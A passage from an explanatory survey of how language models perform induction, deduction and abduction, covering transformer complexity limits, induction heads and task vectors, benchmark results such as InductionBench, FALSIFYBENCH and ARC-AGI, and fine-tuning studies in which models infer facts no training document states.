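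Logicians have developed non-monotonic logics for rules such as "birds fly unless there is reason to think otherwise". Applying this rule to a particular bird means checking that nothing else we know contradicts the conclusion that it flies, and in propositional logic that check is NP-complete. Reasoning in the propositional versions of these logics is typically complete for some level of the polynomial hierarchy, and harder than ordinary propositional deduction.

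### How the depth limits apply

The TC0 limit on a single pass applies to every function from an input to an output, so it covers all three kinds of inference. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) strengthens the case for it by considering transformers with far more numerical precision than is practical. Combining the limit with the costs above, and with the result that chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P, gives this picture:

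| Task, for inputs of any size | One pass | Polynomial number of written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a given list of rules, each with a simple test, prior and likelihood | Possible | Possible |
| Deduction with Horn rules | Impossible if TC0 ≠ P | Possible |
| Abduction with Horn rules that all have a conclusion | Impossible if TC0 ≠ P | Possible |
| Propositional deduction | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NP | Impossible if P ≠ NP |
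| Abduction with any Horn rules | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NP | Impossible if P ≠ NP |
| Finding the smallest consistent automaton | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NP | Impossible if P ≠ NP |

The first row includes the calculation in the number game. A fixed-depth circuit can test all the rules in parallel, multiply each prior by its likelihood and pick the largest result. Induction therefore needs few serial steps when it is given a manageable list of rules and each is easy to test. But some rules are hard to test. Testing one may require running a five-state automaton on a long string, which can be as hard as tracking five cups.

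Merrill and Sabharwal also say that planning and propositional satisfiability (deciding whether a set of statements can all be true at once) are probably too hard for one pass. They add that similar limits often apply to approximate solutions, where theorists have proved that approximation is also hard.

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of concepts spreads through a deep hierarchy in which each concept has prerequisites. It leaves open whether general TC0 circuits can solve this multi-step problem, and so whether a transformer can solve it in a single pass.

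The limits that depend on P ≠ NP apply to every polynomial-time method, including ordinary software, so they don't disadvantage transformers in particular. They also concern the hardest inputs, and practical programs solve many large satisfiability problems quickly.

Adding layers to a transformer doesn't give it a good prior. Suppose two transformers do the number-game calculation perfectly. One gives "powers of two except 32" a tiny prior and is almost certain that 32 satisfies the rule. The other gives "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" equal priors, and puts the odds at about 2 to 1 that 32 doesn't. More layers or written steps wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it comes from the priors. Extra computation can help a model consider more rules or apply a simplicity prior more accurately, but the preference for simple rules has to come from elsewhere, such as the training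 data, the training method or the prompt. Even with a good prior and unlimited computation, the next example might overturn the conclusion.

### Do the three kinds blur together?

In practice, the three kinds of inference are hard to separate. Anwar and colleagues list inductive, abductive, causal, social and situational reasoning as areas that need more study, and call the list "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Salimi and colleagues describe how abduction uses deduction to check that a hypothesis entails the observation and to derive predictions from the hypothesis. They also report that induction and abduction match on every logical property they compare.

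Induction and deduction also overlap in the number game. Given the possible rules, the priors and how the player picks the examples, the 99.8% for 32 follows deductively. The inductive part is choosing those assumptions.

This overlap makes it hard to tell which kind of reasoning a model is doing. It doesn't affect the complexity results, which concern the problem as stated and not the method used to solve it, but it does make research on "abduction" harder to interpret. According to Salimi and colleagues, some studies use the word for ranking plausible hypotheses, while others define it as a set-cover problem, which means choosing hypotheses that together account for all the observations. Ranking a short list can take few serial steps, whereas finding the smallest set cover is NP-hard. Two studies of "abduction" can therefore give models problems that require very different amounts of computation.

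## How models infer rules from examples

Language models can often infer a rule from a few examples in the prompt. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", most will write "slow". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so whatever it learns from the examples must be in the vectors it computes or in text it writes.

### Find a match and copy what followed

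The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. Suppose the prompt is "Olga Petrova plays chess. Yesterday Olga" and each word is one token:

1. In an early layer, another head at "Petrova" attends to the token before it and records in the vector that the previous token was "Olga".
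2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Olga" has a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Olga". It therefore attends to "Petrova".
3. The head copies information from that position, which raises the probability of "Petrova" as the next token.

The method needs two layers because "Petrova" and the second "Olga" share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. It also works for names that never appeared together in training, so it is a very simple form of induction, the inference that what followed once will probably follow again.

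According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. Removing them from small models without feed-forward networks shows that they contribute to in-context learning. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing induction heads hurt learning from examples much more than removing the same share of randomly chosen heads.

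Literal copying can't produce "slow", though, because the word isn't in the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies the meaning of whole words and handles tasks such as translating single words. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

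### Task vectors and Bayesian inference

Two groups, Hendel et al. and Todd et al., separately found in 2023 that models condense the examples in a prompt into a vector that represents the task. If researchers take this vector from a prompt full of antonyms and insert it while the model reads only "fast →", the model tends to write "slow". The second prompt has no examples, so the information about the task must come from the vector. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that learning from examples depends mainly on the attention heads that produce these vectors, especially in larger models, and less on induction heads. Many of the heads that produce the vectors started as induction heads earlier in training, so the two mechanisms may be related.

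Most of this evidence comes from tasks that models learned during training, such as antonyms, translation and capital cities. A task vector may therefore select a task the model has already learned, and the experiments don't show that the vector can encode an unfamiliar rule.

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning amounts to Bayesian inference. Training text comes from many kinds of document, and a model that predicts it well has to work out which kind it is reading. Given a prompt with examples, it would do the same for tasks:

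p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

This is the calculation from the number game, with a prior that comes from the training data. Xie and colleagues proved that it produces in-context learning under idealised assumptions, and showed the effect in small models trained on artificial text. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. This fits the same account, since it suggests that examples help partly by showing what sort of task it is.

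The order of independent examples does not affect a Bayesian calculation, but Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering examples could take a model from excellent results to near chance. Real models therefore approximate Bayesian inference only roughly, at best. The Bayesian account, induction heads and task vectors could all be partly right, because the first concerns which answer a model gives and the other two concern how it computes that answer.

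### Stating a rule, applying it, and doing neither

Suppose a prompt gives the examples 3 8 5 → 8 and 4 9 2 → 9, then asks about 7 1 6. Taking the largest number and taking the number in the middle position both fit the examples, but the first rule gives 7 and the second gives 1. A model could also get 7 without either rule, by picking the number closest to the earlier answers, 8 and 9. This shortcut fails on 20 9 4, where it picks 9 instead of the largest number, 20. A right answer therefore doesn't prove that the model found the rule. A model that states the right rule may also apply it wrongly.

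Some wrong answers come from rules that fit only some of the examples. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a puzzle in which the solver should pick the least common object. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that picks the rightmost object, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The paper suggests that solvers may go through the examples in order and stop checking too early.

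In 2023, Qiu and colleagues found that language models were good at proposing rules but often couldn't apply them. Results improved greatly when separate software tested the rules and carried them out. Wang and colleagues introduced a similar method, hypothesis search, around the same time. As *Schema* (2026) summarises it, a model proposes rules in words and translates them into programs, which the system runs on the examples. Running the programs removes mistakes in applying a rule, but "take the middle number" would still pass the test above. Newer versions give the model more feedback. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) checks each proposed logical formula exactly and uses the objects the formula gets wrong to guide the next proposal.

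Cheng and colleagues compared induction and deduction in *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024). For induction, the model wrote a program from examples and an interpreter ran it, so the model didn't have to apply the rule itself. For deduction, the model was given the rule and had to apply it. The models were nearly perfect at many of the inductive tasks and much worse at deduction in unfamiliar settings, such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. However, a program for addition in base 9 differs from the familiar base 10 program by a single number, so these rules may have been unusually easy to find.

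Later comparisons of induction and deduction conflict. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 55% on artificial induction problems and 33% on deduction problems. In *CL-bench* (2026), where models must learn from long documents or data, they solved inductive tasks about 6% less often than deductive ones. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data but 16.8% of those based on observational data. The choice of problems seems to affect scores more than the kind of inference does.

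### InductionBench

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems where the examples are enough to determine the rule. The model sees pairs of strings and has to find the shortest list of rules that turns each input into its output. The benchmark uses three classes of function. In the first, changes depend on the input string. For example, the rule "a becomes b after a b" turns baa into bba, because only the first a follows a b in the input. In the second, changes depend on the output so far, so the same rule turns baa into bbb, because the first a has already become b when the rule is applied to the second. The third class works like the second, but from right to left.

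The difficulty depends mostly on k, the length of the stretch of text that a rule can take into account, including the character it changes. For rules that look at the input, examples covering every string of up to k letters are sufficient. With two letters and k = 2, that means six examples:

a → a, b → b, aa → aa, ab → ab, ba → bb, bb → bb

With four letters and k = 4, the total is 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340. A known algorithm recovers the function in polynomial time here, although finding the smallest automaton that fits arbitrary examples is NP-hard. The prompt also gives the class of function, k and the alphabet.

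These are results for four letters, k = 4, three rules and twice the sufficient number of examples. The ranges cover the three classes:

| Model | Share of the true rules found | Rule list reproduces every example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7–13% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10–17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3–23% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 27–43% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 63–73% | 10–30% |

Each class had only ten functions in this setting, so 10% is a single success. The two reasoning models found far more of the rules, but one missing or wrong rule makes the whole list incorrect.

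When Hua and colleagues gave the models four or five times the sufficient number of examples, the share of lists that reproduced every example fell almost to zero. Repeating the same examples to make the prompt equally long caused a smaller drop, so length explains only part of the effect. Extra correct examples would not hurt an ideal Bayesian reasoner, because they can only help to rule out wrong answers.

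The benchmark's overall score depends heavily on how it weights the problems. On its main leaderboard, which uses alphabets of five to eight letters, o3-mini scores only 5.7% for rule lists that reproduce every example. The weights grow with the number of possible contexts, so problems with k = 4 make up about 86% of the total weight, and no model solved any of them. With logarithmic weights, o3-mini scores 33.9%.

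A model could in principle solve these problems by checking one context at a time and writing down what it finds, so the results are evidence about what models had learned to do, not about limited depth. The newest model tested was o3-mini, from January 2025.

### When written reasoning makes induction worse

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of problems that required inferring a pattern from examples. Telling the models to reason in writing lowered their accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points compared with having them answer directly. More elaborate reasoning methods lowered it by 8 to 10 points. The loss was greatest on symbolic puzzles and grew with the number of examples in the prompt.

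They found evidence for two causes. One is that written reasoning puts distance between the examples and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Placing a model's reasoning before the examples improved its answers, though they were still worse than answers given without written reasoning. On two sets of problems, reciting or counting did less harm than reasoning, so distance can't be the only cause.

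The other cause is that models often state the wrong rule. On two sets of problems, they were worse at finding the rule than at applying the correct one. Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite, possibly because they filtered the proposed rules and let models revise them. In one of the two sets, which involves translating an artificial language, models both found and applied the rule only 5.3% of the time, yet 16.7% of their answers after written reasoning were right. Some form of pattern matching must have produced many of the right answers despite the stated rule. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) similarly found that models did worse on scientific problems when they had to propose a rule and apply it than when they could infer it implicitly.

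Reasoning models did no better than a model that answered directly, despite using much more computation. On three sets of problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, almost the same as the 26.5% DeepSeek-V3 got by answering directly. The smaller reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B scored 18.7% and 13.5%.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported a larger effect in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed both ordinary and invented rules, such as a piece moving in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models stated more than 90% of the ordinary rules correctly. On one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored 55–65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%.

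Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how an error changes as the reasoning goes on:

error after a step = (1 − γα) × error before it − γ × noise

γ is how far the model shifts its belief at each step, and α, between −1 and 1, is how relevant its current sub-question is. Ignoring noise, if γ = 0.2, each step reduces the error by a fifth when α = 1 and increases it by a tenth when α = −0.5.

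They also claim that there is always a best length of reasoning, beyond which the expected error grows. Their equation doesn't guarantee this. If the step size and the typical quality of the steps stay the same, the average squared error follows

new value = A × old value + B

with fixed positive A and B. A sequence like this never turns around: it keeps falling, keeps rising or stays level. A best length in the middle requires something to change along the way, for example if later sub-questions are less relevant than earlier ones.

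In three reasoning models, 40% to 61% of the annotated errors in each game came from doing arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. Others came from making up rules or generalising from too few examples. Accuracy on several invented rules rose by 20–40% when the researchers gave the models a fixed structure for their reasoning, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With this help, the reasoning models overtook the non-reasoning ones in most games, so the harm seems to come from how these models reasoned rather than from writing out their reasoning.

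The comparison is also uneven. Three of the four reasoning models were small versions, including a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, while the models they were compared with included the full-sized GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule was correct, including its own.

### Newer models, and choosing what to ask

Newer reasoning models do better, at least when they can choose their own examples. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts a 1960 psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. Many guess "even numbers increasing by two" and test it with sets such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule is "any increasing sequence", so every such test succeeds without showing that the guess is wrong.

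In the new version, a model sees three items, such as three vertebrates, when the rule is "animals". It can test other sets of three items for up to 20 turns. Testing more vertebrates never reveals that the rule is broader, but testing three insects does. Over 100 games, the results included:

| Model | Type | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | Reasoning | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning | 68% |
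| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Non-reasoning | 41% |
| Other non-reasoning models | Non-reasoning | 33–35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reasoning | 21% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Reasoning | 12% |

Models that ran more tests aimed at refuting their own guesses tended to win more often. GPT-5.2-Chat predicted a result that would confirm its current guess in only 27% of its tests, compared with 66–82% for the non-reasoning models. Each model also gave itself feedback, which was sometimes wrong, but a statistical analysis found no clear effect of this on the results.

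This isn't a direct repeat of the 2025 experiments, because planning a useful test may benefit more from written reasoning than spotting a pattern does. But the poor results of the two smallest reasoning models suggest that size was part of the earlier problem. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* found that techniques meant to improve deduction, including reinforcement learning, moderately improved induction and abduction.

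Software can also choose the tests. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a method for selecting the questions that best distinguish the likely programs. The method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The best-known tests of induction in AI are the ARC-AGI series. François Chollet introduced the first, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. He argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough practice or data, and that a test should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. A task usually shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then draw the output for a new input. For instance, the output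 might be the largest shape in the input grid. Each task has its own rule and requires only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, still cited scores below 20% as evidence that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Zheng and colleagues had found that written reasoning hurt performance on several tests, including ARC-AGI-1, but the later score on that test shows that the weakness was not permanent.

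ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, explains that fixed sets of puzzles become easier to overfit as developers train models on data aimed at those puzzles.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level a model completes:

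score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. A score of 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished only 7.8% of the games. The best scores on ARC Prize's standard test rose quickly:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
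| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The launch figure is a later revision by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The Opus 4.8 figure comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto's commentary on these results.

### Model, harness, search or training?

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep notes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and shortens old material in long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000.

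This difference is plausible because a player has to remember which ideas about the rules earlier moves have ruled out, and a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work them out again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this case for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% with preserved reasoning and shortened context, almost five times its official 7.8%. The title claims only a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

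Some harnesses contain human solutions. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to harnesses that include knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

The model also matters. On the standard test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

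The effect of search is harder to isolate. The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can consider any number of hypotheses between moves without a penalty. But long reasoning contributed little in the more generous harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% there with its reasoning effort set to "none". The model still took many turns and saw the result of each move, however, so it could test hypotheses by playing.

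Training on similar games may explain some of the gains. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, though there is no evidence that the model was trained on the test games. ARC Prize attributes the model's score to better logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on particular genres of game, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

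## How models infer explanations and hidden facts

Induction infers a rule from examples that helps predict further cases, whereas abduction seeks an explanation for a particular observation. Salimi and colleagues divide abduction into two stages: generating hypotheses that would explain the observation, then selecting the best one by criteria such as simplicity and fit with background knowledge. This definition combines Peirce's meaning of "abduction" with the modern one. Many benchmarks test only one stage.

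### Choosing an explanation and producing one

ART, a benchmark of everyday abduction, comes from a 2020 paper by Bhagavatula and colleagues. In its multiple-choice version, each item has two observations and two hypotheses about what connects them. An item in this format might be:

- First observation: Dana locked her bicycle outside the library.
- Second observation: Dana walked home and phoned the police.
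- Hypothesis 1: Someone stole the bicycle while Dana was inside.
- Hypothesis 2: Dana borrowed a book about bicycles.

Both hypotheses could be true, but only the theft would explain the phone call. This version tests selection, and a model might pass it just by associating "stole" with "police". Another version tests generation by giving the model only the observations and having it write the missing event.

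Salimi and colleagues ran eleven models on both kinds of task. These are the selection results for two of them, including GPT-5.4, the newest:

| Selection task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART: which event connects two observations | 87.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE: which of two causes led to an event | 87.4% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| DDXPlus: rank a list of diagnoses, with the right one first | 75.2% | 79.8% | Not reported |
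| True Detective: solve a long mystery story | 39.7% | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR: name the culprit in a short murder mystery | 68.0% | 60.8% | 92.1% |

The models were close to human level on the short items and far below it on the murder mysteries, where the clues are spread through a long text. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o on the mysteries. The models had to answer with only the number of their chosen option, so the scores may understate what they could do if they wrote out the case against each suspect.

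In the generation tasks, the models had to supply the explanation themselves:

| Generation task | Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus: suggest three diagnoses | Right diagnosis among them | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| AbductionRules: supply one fact that would make a conclusion follow | Exact answer | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| ProofWriter: list every single fact that would do so | Complete list | 14.0% | 21.5% |
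| UNcommonsense: explain a surprising outcome | Preferred to an explanation by a person | 56.0% | 84.0% |

The medical cases give the clearest comparison between the two stages. GPT-5.4 ranked the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when it had a list of possible diagnoses, but only 63.0% of the time when it had to suggest three without a list. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which accepted exact synonyms but rejected broader or narrower names for the same illness. The list also rules out every disease that isn't on it. With a list, even the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, put the right diagnosis in its top three 70% of the time.

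Open-ended explanations are hard to score because a good one may not resemble the reference answer. In one UNcommonsense example, the guests at a barbecue are bored. The reference explanation is that the host planned nothing except the food, but many others would work as well. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest scores for similarity to the reference texts, yet a different language model, acting as judge, preferred its explanations far more often than those of any other model tested.

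Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. Models with high deductive scores often had low abductive ones. But the pool mixes different datasets and older models, from T5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Scores also depend heavily on the dataset. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on one formal test of abduction and 21.5% on another. A 2023 survey by Luo and colleagues found that abduction was the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models.

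### Turning a syllogism into an abduction

A fairer comparison of deduction and abduction would use the same statements for both. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) took valid syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and swapped the second premise with the conclusion, as in Peirce's example with the beans. In one item, the rule is that everything from the bag is white, the observation is that these balls are white, and the hypothesis is that they were in the bag. The model chooses between this hypothesis, its negation and "neither is a good explanation". A hypothesis counts as an explanation if it and the rule together imply the observation.

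The researchers made 27 sets of terms such as "balls", "white" and "in the bag". They used each set in eight patterns, varying the order of the terms in the rule, whether it began with "all" or "no", and whether the observation was negative. This gave 216 abductive items and 216 matching deductive ones. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt:

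| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 72.2% | 28.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.5% | 28.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 84.7% |

Models scored lower on abduction than on deduction in every comparison. The right answer was "neither" for half the items, so always choosing it would have scored 50%, higher than seven of the eight abduction results.

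Each of the 108 "neither" items includes an option that follows deductively from the premises but doesn't explain the observation, and GPT-4, without examples, usually chose that option. Suppose the rule is that all white things were in the bag, and we observe that these balls are white. It follows that the balls were in the bag, but this doesn't explain their colour, because the rule allows things of other colours in the bag too. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 chose the deductive option 103 times. It never chose "neither". On the 108 items that did have a good explanation among the options, it was right 83% of the time.

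GPT-4 therefore seems to have often picked a statement that had to be true over one that would explain the observation. This is an error, since it was asked for an explanation, but it doesn't mean that the model couldn't find explanations. Abe and colleagues agree that deduction influenced the answers, but they doubt that GPT-4 simply mistook the task for deduction, because its answers matched the deductive ones less often than in actual deduction tasks.

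They also looked for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its form. Some of the rules contradicted common sense, such as "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". Without examples, GPT-4's accuracy on abduction was 47.0% with rules that fitted common sense and 34.8% with rules that contradicted it. For deduction, the figures were 74.2% and 68.2%. Each group had 66 items, so the larger difference amounts to eight answers, which is small compared with the effect of the "neither" items.

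Belief bias is a clear fault in deduction, because whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. In abduction, background beliefs normally should matter, because they help determine which hypothesis is most probable. A doctor who ignored how common a disease is, for example, would make worse diagnoses. But when the form of a test item fixes the right answer, as it does here, being influenced by background beliefs is a mistake.

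### Whether the gap would last

The syllogism study tested no reasoning models and capped answers at ten tokens, which left no room for written steps. Each item needs only a short check of whether the rule and the hypothesis together entail the observation. A model that wrote out this check for each option could probably do much better. Eight worked examples narrowed the gap between deduction and abduction for Llama 3 70B from 16 to 9 points, but widened GPT-4's from 31 to 67. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on AbductionRules also suggests that newer models can handle short formal abductions. The gap on syllogisms may therefore be due more to the limits of these older models and the test conditions than to abduction itself.

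The difficulty of producing a diagnosis without a list to choose from seems more likely to persist, because GPT-5.4 still had it. But DDXPlus presents all the evidence at once, whereas a doctor can order a test and change the diagnosis when the result arrives. Salimi and colleagues criticise most benchmarks for fixing the evidence in advance. They also point out that much relevant work goes by other names, such as debugging in software and hypothesis generation in biomedicine, and that researchers seldom compare these tasks. It is therefore unclear from existing scores whether models are still worse at abduction than at deduction in fault finding or science.

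### Do models abduce or only appear to?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that language models perform abduction, even when their explanations are good. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model writes by picking likely next tokens.
2. The training texts contain a vast number of explanations that people reached by abduction.
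3. When someone asks why something happened, a likely continuation is therefore a text that looks like an inference to the best explanation.
4. The model doesn't check this text against the world, and it has no concept of truth to check it by.

For example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, then concludes that the battery is more likely. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model has reproduced both the usual causes and the usual way of ending such an answer. They add that models tend to offer an explanation even when the evidence doesn't justify one, whereas a careful person would ask for more information.

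A functionalist would reply that abduction is defined by what a system does. On this view, generating hypotheses, ranking them sensibly and revising them when the evidence changes is enough to count as abduction, provided the system does all this well on new cases.

A process that uses probabilities can still infer explanations. Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network, which links diseases to symptoms by probabilities, effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it computes the most probable diagnosis. Such a network has explicit variables for the diseases, while a language model outputs a distribution over tokens. But a language model may also represent hypotheses internally, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas before naming the state capital. How language models represent and compare rival explanations is still largely unknown, as Salimi and colleagues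 note.

Another candidate is contact with the world. Floridi and colleagues follow a tradition that separates discovering a hypothesis from justifying it, and hold that language models seem to do only the discovering. But Peirce used "abduction" to mean forming hypotheses for later testing, so on his definition they come close to conceding that models perform abduction. People also form hypotheses without testing them, as a doctor does when reading another doctor's notes. And some models can test their ideas if they have the means. In the game based on 2, 4, 6, GPT-5.2-Chat often chose tests that could refute its own guess. Floridi and colleagues argue that having to add an "abduction engine" to a model would only confirm their view. This is a fair point if the addition is a separate program that does the reasoning, but it is less convincing if the addition only supplies test results, which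 human investigators need too.

They also mention understanding, awareness of one's own ignorance and experience of the physical world. If a model were unaware of its ignorance, its behaviour would show it, for instance if it rarely asked for evidence it needed. Understanding is harder to test. If lacking it did not change which hypotheses a system produced, or how it ranked and revised them, the remaining disagreement would be about minds rather than inference.

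However, the functional reply applies only to models that do well on new cases, because a system could answer familiar questions by looking up stored explanations, without inferring anything. Floridi and colleagues cite studies in which models failed after small changes to a familiar puzzle. If such failures are common, the reply doesn't apply to those models. Facts that no text has ever stated are a useful test of inference, because stored explanations wouldn't help a model find them.

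### Facts that no training document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) created hidden facts by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means training them further on new data. In one experiment, the new data referred to places by code names such as "City 50337". Each document gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city, such as the 16,900 km between City 50337 and Sydney. No document said that City 50337 was Paris.

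One exact distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third generally determines which point is correct. The researchers made this harder by adding noise to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km away. The model also never saw the distances together, so it had to retain what it learned from one document in its weights while training on the next. It trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities.

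The researchers then asked about City 50337 without including any of the distances in the prompt or allowing written reasoning. On average, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a common local food, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. This fits Balesni and colleagues' later finding that models can often combine a new fact (here, which city the code name refers to) with an older one (what people eat there).

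Four other tasks had different kinds of hidden fact:

| Hidden fact | Training data | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a coin lands heads | Single coin flips | Low accuracy, but its probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 fine-tuned models |
| A function, such as x + 14 | Single inputs with their outputs | Stated most of the simple functions in code, but struggled with more complex linear ones |
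| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables are odd or even | Gave the right values an average probability of 80% |
| Which two of five functions produced the data | Inputs and outputs, with no name for either function | Poor, though better than the baseline |

The coin task shows that fine-tuning can combine a lot of evidence, since telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, according to Treutlein and colleagues. The models were worse at combining several hidden facts. When a question required applying one learned function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6 points, even after training on similar questions about other functions.

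GPT-3.5 did worse when the training documents were in the prompt instead, and it essentially failed on the city, coin and variable tasks. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably inferred the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the documents and solving the problem when asked. The prompts held at most 200 examples and the models couldn't write out their reasoning, so this isn't a general comparison of the two ways of learning. If the conclusion is right, the limit on serial steps in a single pass doesn't restrict the inference, because training consists of many successive updates.

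Treutlein and colleagues call this ability "inductive" because it combines many observations. The city task also fits the definition of abduction, since "City 50337 is Paris" is a hypothesis that would explain all the distances. The training texts didn't contain that explanation, so Floridi and colleagues couldn't say the model had copied it, though they could still call the process statistical inference.

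### What fine-tuning might be finding
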